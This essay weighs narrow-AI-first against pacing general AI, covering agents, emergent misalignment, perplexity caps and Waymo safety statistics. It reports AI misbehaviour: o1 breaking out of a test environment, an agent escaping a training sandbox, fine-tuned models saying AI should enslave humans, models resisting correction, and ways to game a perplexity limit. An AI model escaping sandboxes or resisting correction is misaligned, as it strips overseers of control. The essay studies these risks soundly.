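In fields such as chess, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, the inputs are positions, pressures or chains of amino acids rather than sentences. Programs can learn from a large, uniform archive or a perfect simulator, and there is a clear measure of success. Training on text such as novels does very little to improve a forecast of air pressure over the Atlantic. Specialised programs are also fast and cheap to run. A chess engine can examine millions of positions in the time a language model takes to write a paragraph.

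All of these comparisons predate the general models of 2026, and recent predictions about what such models can't do have held up poorly. Williams reports that experienced forecasters had given AI a 10 per cent chance of solving another of the Millennium problems, the group that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. Specialist programs may lose their lead in accuracy, but they will probably remain faster and cheaper because a program that does one thing can leave out everything else.

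Even a permanent lead for specialised programs would do little to keep general systems out of a field. A general model that can run Stockfish, for example, plays chess as well as Stockfish does. The success of specialised programs is therefore a reason to continue building them, and it supports the preference version of the strategy, but it provides little support for the hope that they will make general models unnecessary.

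### Why agents outperform tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, challenges a different part of the narrow-first position. A "tool AI" only gives answers and leaves people to decide what to do with them, while an "agent AI" takes actions itself. Gwern argues that agent AIs will be both more economically competitive and more intelligent than tool AIs.

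The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose the clinic's model spends a minute on each renewal and a pharmacist spends another approving it. An infinitely fast model would only double the clinic's output, so as models get faster, the pharmacist's minute becomes the obvious thing to cut. The person may eventually make the results worse, too. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they picked among its suggestions. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

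Gwern's argument about intelligence uses a broad sense of "action" that includes any choice a system makes about its own learning or thinking, such as which data to study, how long to work on a problem and how to design its successor. A toy example shows why such choices help. Suppose a system has to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example reveals only whether one point lies above or below it. If the examples arrive at random, the system needs on the order of 1/*ε* of them to get within *ε* of the cut-off. If it can choose each point, it can keep halving the interval and needs only about log₂(1/*ε*). For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that is ten examples instead of roughly a thousand.

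AlphaGo, the best-known real case, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then surpassed every human player by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that no human had reached. Gwern also argues that the best agent, given enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful, can't be worse than the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions.

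Gwern supports the argument with convincing evidence, but much of it has little to do with dangerous autonomy. A system that picks which scan a radiologist should label next takes an "action" but gains no power over the hospital. AlphaGo was an agent and stayed narrow. The argument is therefore strongest against the oracles and other passive tools that Aguirre would allow, and it barely applies to a self-driving car, which is already an agent. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation, and that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop their adoption.

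Large language models got most of their knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text, which is how a tool learns. But users started connecting them to other software almost immediately, and later training has made them more agentic. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

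A planning tool could recommend that it be given more authority even if it has no drive to gain it. As *Tools want to become agents* points out, the best plan for reaching a goal uses the available resources efficiently, and the AI is one of those resources. If a clinic asked how to clear a backlog of prescription renewals, a good planner might well recommend that the clinic let it approve them. The clinic can refuse to consider such plans, but then it has to accept a less effective one.

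### Chains of narrow services

Drexler's services model is meant to make general agents unnecessary, because many limited services can together perform any task. Critics argue that, for the same reason, limiting each service doesn't limit what the combined system can do.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 services, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to run five in sequence if services can repeat, which is more than any regulator could test. But most combinations would be useless, and long chains are fragile. If each step works 99 per cent of the time and a single failure ruins the result, a 20-step chain succeeds only about 82 per cent of the time.

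A chain's generality comes from the part that decides which service to call next. If engineers fix the order, for example by translating a letter, extracting the drug's name and then looking up the dose, the result is another narrow system. A planner that can take any request, choose services, detect that a step has failed and try another needs extensive knowledge of all the services, so it will usually be a general model. Chaining therefore mostly moves general ability into the planner rather than creating it, and the planner is a much better place for a gate than any of the 20 services.

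Progress in tools might also make a later move to agents more abrupt. *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that language models are not an existential threat in themselves, but that they give ready-made planning ability to whoever builds an agent. It also suggests that, since people will build agents anyway, it might be better to speed up research on agents and slow down work on tools, so that the first influential agents have weaker tools to draw on. This is nearly the opposite of deploying narrow AI first. In the earlier calculation, a decade of excellent tools could raise *p*₁, the risk that remains after waiting.

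The worry is reasonable, but it depends heavily on agents being unavoidable. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts that anyone who can build a well-behaved agent from tools can probably build a badly behaved one the same way. It considers this hardly an argument against any one line of safety research, because the danger seems to be present everywhere.

### Exceptions, and what is inside a driverless car

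Narrow systems learn mostly from routine cases. Gwern points out that human experts avoid the most catastrophic mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of the situations that follow such mistakes or of how to recover from them. A tool trained on those records may be dangerous even if it has no goals, because it is incompetent outside normal conditions.

Driving shows how varied "normal conditions" can be. A driver has to make sense of hand signals from a police officer, a mattress on the motorway and a child's ball that rolls out from between parked cars. Waymo has recalled its software over collisions with chains and gates, and again over its cars' behaviour around stopped school buses. Each of these situations is easy to learn once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can list them all.

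Waymo has responded by using general models to develop its cars. In 2024 its researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini. Training EMMA jointly on path planning, object detection and road mapping improved its results on all three. But EMMA needed a lot of computation, could process only a few camera frames at a time, and did not use lidar or radar. In December 2025 Waymo described the system behind its robotaxis. A fast component combines data from the car's sensors, while a second component, trained with the help of Gemini and then fine-tuned on driving, interprets rare scenes. Waymo gave the example of a vehicle on fire, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but a sensible driver would take another route.

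The self-driving car, the standard example of narrow AI, now contains knowledge that came from a general model. It is still narrow in its tools, since it can steer, brake and signal but can't send emails, and Aguirre's claim that it poses a negligible risk of escaping human control still looks right. But it is no longer evidence that developers can reach this level of performance without general AI. However, Waymo was already carrying the public in cars with nobody at the wheel in 2020, three years before Gemini existed, so general models weren't necessary to start the service, though they seem to have helped with unusual cases.

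Another, easier way to deal with exceptions is to hand them to a person. The clinic's system doesn't have to understand an odd request if it can recognise that the request is odd and send it to a pharmacist. But it has to recognise odd requests very reliably. If 200 in every 10,000 renewals are exceptional and the system catches 95 per cent of them, it still misses ten. That matches the number of harmful mistakes the pharmacists made in the earlier example, though not all ten misses would do harm. Handing over is harder for a car, which can't always stop where it is and wait for advice.

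### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" suggest that training a general model on one task can change its behaviour on others.

In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave practically no such answers. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it to teach a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered as well as the code itself.

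Later researchers found the effect with other subjects. Turner and colleagues (2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports, and got misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent. To avoid relying on machine-written text, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, added real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. One dataset contained the most upvoted answer to each question and the other the most downvoted. Both produced broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers produced more. The upvoted answers, surprisingly, may have had this effect partly because further training of any kind wears away some of a model's earlier safety training.

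Zhang and colleagues also found that, in most cases, misalignment grew as the model learned its narrow task better. They tried several learning schedules on one dataset of risky financial advice, and none produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues also suggests that a model can learn to be bad in general more easily than in one field only.

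The percentages deserve less confidence than the effect. Researchers usually ask another AI model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. After testing eight models and 13 datasets, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

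*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that the misalignment is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. Its experiments reproduced the misalignment, and at first a few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once. But the apparent cure depended largely on differences in the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. This brittleness isn't much comfort to a regulator, who would like to know in advance whether a given dataset will cause misalignment.

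The experiments matter for general models that have been specialised, which is what many products sold as narrow now are. They don't apply to a system trained from the start for a narrow task. A scan reader trained on badly labelled scans only becomes worse at reading scans. Most of the experiments used deliberately harmful data, so they don't establish how often ordinary specialisation goes wrong, but they give regulators a reason to test a fine-tuned model outside its domain as well as inside it. If the clinic fine-tunes its model on records from a careless pharmacy, a domain gate that examines only renewals could miss problems in the model's notes to patients.

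### Distilling a narrow system from a general one

Supporters of narrow AI can accept much of this and still reply that a general model need not be the thing people deploy. Developers can use it as a teacher. In distillation, the developer gives the teacher a large number of inputs from one domain and records its answers, usually with a probability for each. A smaller student model then learns to reproduce them. If *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the teacher gives to answer *y* on input *x*, and *q*(*y* | *x*) is the student's, a common method adjusts the student to reduce the average over all inputs of

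Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The quantity is zero when student and teacher agree exactly.

For the clinic, the teacher might give one request a 97 per cent chance of being safe to renew and another only 60 per cent. The student learns more from those numbers than from a bare "renew", because they show which cases are close. If the student is a small new network with two outputs, "renew" and "refer", it is narrow by training, yet it has gained something from the teacher's breadth. Waymo already does a version of this, training large models and then distilling them into smaller ones that run in the car.

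Distillation has technical limits. The student learns only from the inputs its developers thought to include, so the problem of exceptions returns. It can also acquire traits they didn't intend to pass on. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those sequences. The second model also developed a preference for owls, although the sequences contained no reference to them. This happened when both models had started from the same base model, but not when their base models differed. A developer who wants to avoid such transfer should therefore build the student from scratch, or at least from a different base.

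If the best narrow systems are trained by general ones, somebody must build a general system first, which weakens the strategy. Developers can still deploy the narrow systems first and keep the general one in the laboratory, but they lose the protection of not having built it. Staff can use the general system internally, thieves can copy its weights, and its owner will always have a commercial reason to release it. The strict version of the strategy, which forbids building general systems, would also rule out every narrow system that depends on one.

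How much this matters depends on how capable the teacher model has to be. Capable general models already exist, so distilling a renewal checker from one of them doesn't require building another. The narrow-first strategy runs into conflict when a developer says that a worthwhile narrow tool, perhaps one for designing cancer drugs, needs a more capable teacher than any available today. Fields with large archives of measurements can often do without a teacher, as weather models do by learning mainly from weather data. In fields without such archives, a general model is likely to be the cheapest source of training labels, and its owner will have a reasonable safety argument for building the next one.

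## The case for pacing general AI as a whole instead

Some people accept that companies will build and sell general models, and seek safety by limiting how fast the models improve, how capable they become or how quickly they spread. Their proposals range from releasing each model in small steps to stopping development at an agreed level.

### Gradual release

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". The company releases a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from one to make the next safer.

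The case for pacing general AI as a whole depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump. If it did, developers could practise for the jump only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, each release shows developers how people use and misuse a model, and gives everyone else time to adapt. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the company's chief executive, called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in hindsight, but credited it with leading OpenAI to this strategy of successive releases. He added that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy.

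Releasing a model exposes problems that testers miss. If thousands of pharmacists use a general model as an assistant, they will soon come across odd requests and local abbreviations that nobody thought to test, and the developer can fix the model's mistakes in handling them. But this works only if each release is a small step from the last and the mistakes are reversible.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the first condition. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, he argues that AI has already made several discontinuous jumps and will make more, and that current trends in its behaviour could reverse once it is capable enough. Even steady progress can pass through the range of human ability very quickly. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Go, where within a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals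 to never losing one against the strongest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. At that pace, society would have a little over six months to adapt to a gain that previously took a year.

The second condition holds for most mistakes, since a company can patch or withdraw a faulty model, but it fails if the first serious error is irreversible. If each release has a 1 per cent chance of such an error, the chance of at least one in 20 releases is about 18 per cent. Gradual release lowers this risk only if smaller failures give warning of the large one, and a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to resist correction would give no such warning. Bensinger and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect human extinction if anyone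 builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

OpenAI concedes part of this. It says the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, and that it might then test them in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release technologies the AI has developed "rather than the AI itself". Releasing only the technologies is close to deploying narrow AI first, but it has the same weakness as distillation because somebody has still built the general model.

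### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor take a more relaxed view. They think the world already slows AI down and that its large economic effects will take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between new AI methods, the products built with them, and people's adoption of those products. A new model can appear overnight, but a hospital still has to buy a product, change its procedures and retrain its staff. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, and its productivity benefits hardly showed for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours.

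Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. A tool from the health software company Epic seemed very accurate at predicting sepsis, but it missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so part of its apparent accuracy came from diagnoses that doctors had already made.

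Driving shows why each field has its own timetable. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, improved within a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because a bad trial on the road can kill somebody. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such loops to run separately in each sector, and sometimes in each organisation.

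On this view, a deliberate domain gate looks partly redundant. Medical regulators, for example, already have one, and a second would add paperwork without much safety. Narayanan and Kapoor mention credible concerns that existing rules for high-risk AI are already too onerous. But their account supports the main assumption of the licensing version, that evidence from one field is of little use in judging another. A new gate would make the most difference in fields where mistakes can be serious and there is no regulator yet. Narayanan and Kapoor favour regulating such fields as they appear, and cite the circuit breakers that now halt trading after events like the "flash crash" of 2010. They reject drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence, which would include the strict version.

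The account is convincing about hospitals but much less so about the companies that build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think risks arise mainly from deployment, so they consider the speed of progress in AI methods less important. But an agent can cause trouble before any customer adopts it, and slow procurement in hospitals doesn't protect against that. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

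### Limits on speed and limits on level

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan to slow general AI. Reece (2026) wrote in *Today's AI safety posts* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI with how much smarter than people AI should become.

Amodei promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later models. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day rule is a small domain gate, since it restricts the model from one kind of work but not others. However, the restriction ends after 14 days even if no one has learned anything about the model by then.

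In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argue that AI companies should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argue that humans may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

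As Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair to a first proposal, but an agreement would need all three details, and competition law may make it risky for rival companies to settle them among themselves.

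### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token. If the *N* tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, then

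loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model reads a four-token line of code and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, whose fourth root is about 0.447. The perplexity is 1/0.447, or 2.24, and the loss is 0.80. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

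OpenAI runs the test on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. It tests models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, those figures correspond to perplexities of 2.69 and 2.14, a small difference for such a large change in ability.

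In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that models gain surprising abilities mainly by getting better at prediction. He expects further transformative abilities at a prediction loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree not to cross a limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

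A single number that covers every subject is attractive, especially when benchmarks go out of date so quickly, but it is harder to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. If one model gives a whole word a probability of ¼, its perplexity on that word is 4. If another splits the word in two and gives each half ½, its perplexity per token is 2, even though it predicted the word equally well. Researchers can correct for this by measuring loss per character.

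### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards them for good results. Developers can also shift the loss by changing the training data or the test format. And a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

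oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, takes figures from Kaplan's article that clearly show the first drawback. The last column is Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the rule would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Capabilities grew faster than before over much of that time, by Epoch AI's measure. Pretraining has since started improving again, so perplexity may be more informative about the models of 2026 than about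 those of 2024.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap could achieve. Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's index to their perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap would therefore leave about 52 per cent of the progress in place (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. The share could be larger under a real cap, because companies would move researchers and computing power to whatever the cap didn't restrict.

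Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give the first Z in the test a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite, so it would satisfy any limit. More subtly, a model could give one token in a thousand a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, which would add about 0.1 to its loss, more than two fifths of the improvement from 0.99 to 0.76. Competent auditors would probably catch both tricks, but Larsen and colleagues warn that some cases would be unclear, such as a company that stops training its models to predict the next token.

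Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods that the cap stops them from using. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the cap, capabilities could catch up very quickly. They still support the proposal because even a temporary delay gives more time, and companies could add other limits later. Their position seems right as long as nobody treats a perplexity score as evidence that a model is safe.

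### What each kind of limit misses

Overall limits have a more basic problem that better measures would not fix. An index could, for example, average a model's scores, from 0 to 100, in 20 fields. A jump in hacking from 40 to 80, of the kind that led Anthropic to restrict a model in April 2026, would raise the average by two points, as would a two-point gain in every field. The index would rise equally in both cases, although only the first model had suddenly become dangerous.

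Domain gates have the opposite weakness. Suppose the clinic's supplier replaces its model with a far more capable one, and both make four harmful mistakes in every 10,000 renewals. The new model passes the renewals test just as the old one did, even if it can also break into the pharmacy's computers. A regulator could add a test for hacking, but would first have to anticipate the need for one, and Pachocki admits that companies may not yet be testing for the abilities that come next.

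Regulators could therefore use overall measures to decide when to repeat their domain tests. After a large rise in general capability, a system would have to qualify again in fields where it already had permission to act. Kaplan's alternative to a loss limit partly combines the two approaches. As oaoage reports, Anthropic plans to track overall capability, how well models evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. The last two test particular abilities, chosen because they matter most to keeping control.

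Overall limits are also harder to lift. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume development, and preferred capping computing power or delaying deployment. By contrast, a regulator deciding whether to let driverless cars into another city can at least compare their crash record with that of human drivers.

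## Robotaxis and proof of better-than-human performance

Driverless taxis are the best available test of whether anyone can show that a narrow system outperforms people, because crash records exist for both. Police forces have recorded human crashes for decades, and US regulators make companies report their driverless cars' crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compares very well with human drivers on crashes. Its cars have also driven past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones, but these failures hardly show in the crash figures because the cars usually didn't hit anything.

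### Where the cars may drive

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its maker designed it to operate. Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018) gives an early example. California let Waymo test cars with nobody at the wheel. The cars had to stay inside an area marked on a map, where they could drive by day and night, in fog and light rain, on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph.

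Waymo's permitted area has since grown in steps. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that Waymo could once operate only on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and in an area mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. On 21 November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) opened the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to the company. In *Advice Letter 0004*, Waymo asked a second agency, which regulates passenger services, to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area. Waymo also enters each new city gradually, starting with closed-course trials and moving on to phased tests on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It now operates in 15 US cities.

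California's permit process for driverless cars is probably the nearest thing to a working domain gate, but it does not require a company to show that its cars outperform people. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents the rules adopted in April 2026 as a comprehensive update. Mishra (2026) reports that makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy. Human drivers on the streets Waymo uses have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 in 50,000 miles. A fleet no better than those drivers would therefore finish a test phase without an injury crash about 83 per cent of the time. The required mileage can expose a very unsafe system, but it is too short to show that a system is superhuman.

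A developer can narrow a robotaxi's design domain as well as expand it. Waymo disclosed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. It had no permanent fix, so it tightened the weather limits and updated the cars' maps. According to NHTSA, all the affected cars had this interim remedy by 20 April 2026. The maker of a general assistant would struggle to do the same, because nobody knows the full range of requests it will receive.

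### Choosing the human driver

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers. Their crashes are hard to compare because companies have to report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, however slight, while human drivers often don't call the police about a dented bumper. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure somebody or set off an airbag.

Waymo's researchers estimate the human crash rate from police reports and mileage estimates in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's mileage covers only its own cars, so comparing their crash rate with the one-in-200 figure would make them look about twice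 as bad as they are.

The researchers then adjust for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so they average three. If robotaxis do three quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five. The adjustment doesn't cover every difference. For example, it can't account for the greater danger of driving late at night, because Waymo has only annual averages for human mileage in each place.

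Waymo also corrects its benchmark for injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of the total. For every 68 reported crashes, the benchmark assumes 100. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so it may slightly understate its advantage there.

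The human benchmark for crash rates is an average of everybody on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo uses a stricter standard in its collision tests, an imaginary driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. It can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Human drivers also have older cars on average, but this seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury insurance claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

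Reacting better than a very attentive driver may not be enough to show that a robotaxi drives more safely than a person. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before the impact, and that a fully attentive person would have hit the child at about 14. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given that parents were dropping off their children at the time. A careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with, which Waymo's comparison doesn't take into account.

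### The record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

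The gains are uneven. The next table compares the number of injury crashes Waymo had with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
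| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Intersection crashes account for nearly half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes have only halved, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. A likely reason is that a car can't do much about a driver who hits it from behind. But Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, and a car that brakes unexpectedly can also cause such a crash. Waymo has had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference small enough to be chance.

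Waymo produced nearly all of this evidence. The crash counts come from its mandatory reports to NHTSA, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Waymo's researchers also published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, in papers covering 7.1 million and then 56.7 million miles, so the reviewers saw about a fifth of the present mileage. Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation, and that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. It would be more useful for an outside body to choose the benchmark than to repeat Waymo's calculation.

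### How certain the numbers are

Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82 per cent. This implies that human drivers would have had about 58 (55 / 0.9482) and that Waymo's cars were in three.

Three is a small number, and luck could have made it one or six. If crashes happen independently and the true average for this mileage is *λ*, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them:

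P(*k*) = e^(−*λ*) × *λ*^*k* / *k*!

A 95 per cent interval consists of the values of *λ* that are reasonably consistent with three crashes. It runs from 0.62, the average at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5 per cent chance, to 8.77, the average at which three or fewer would have the same chance. Compared with 58, these limits imply that Waymo reduced serious crashes by between 85 and 99 per cent.

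This interval accounts for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. However, the benchmark would have to be 6.6 times too high for the interval's upper limit to match the human crash rate, and Waymo's critics have found no error close to that size. On city streets in the places where Waymo operates, its cars almost certainly have far fewer serious crashes than the average driver.

The claim is weaker for individual cities, and regulators grant permission city by city. Waymo's table shows a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. Injury crashes are far more frequent, and the Atlanta data for them do show a clear improvement over human drivers. Waymo's record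 in other cities is also some reason to expect fewer serious crashes in Atlanta. But its Atlanta record would not yet meet a strict standard that required separate proof of fewer serious crashes in every city.

### Why the same miles say little about deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a fleet to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher, it would have to drive

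−ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without killing anybody. This is the rule that gave the imaginary clinic its 300,000 prescription renewals without a disaster.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of RAND's figure, and it has certainly driven further by now. But reaching that figure would show better-than-human performance only if nobody had died. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most three of its crashes through June were fatal. At the human rate, there would be about three deaths over that distance.

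| Fatal crashes among the three | 95% interval per 100 million miles | Compared with 1.09 for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.36 | Could be higher or lower |
| 1 | 0.01 to 2.05 | Could be higher or lower |
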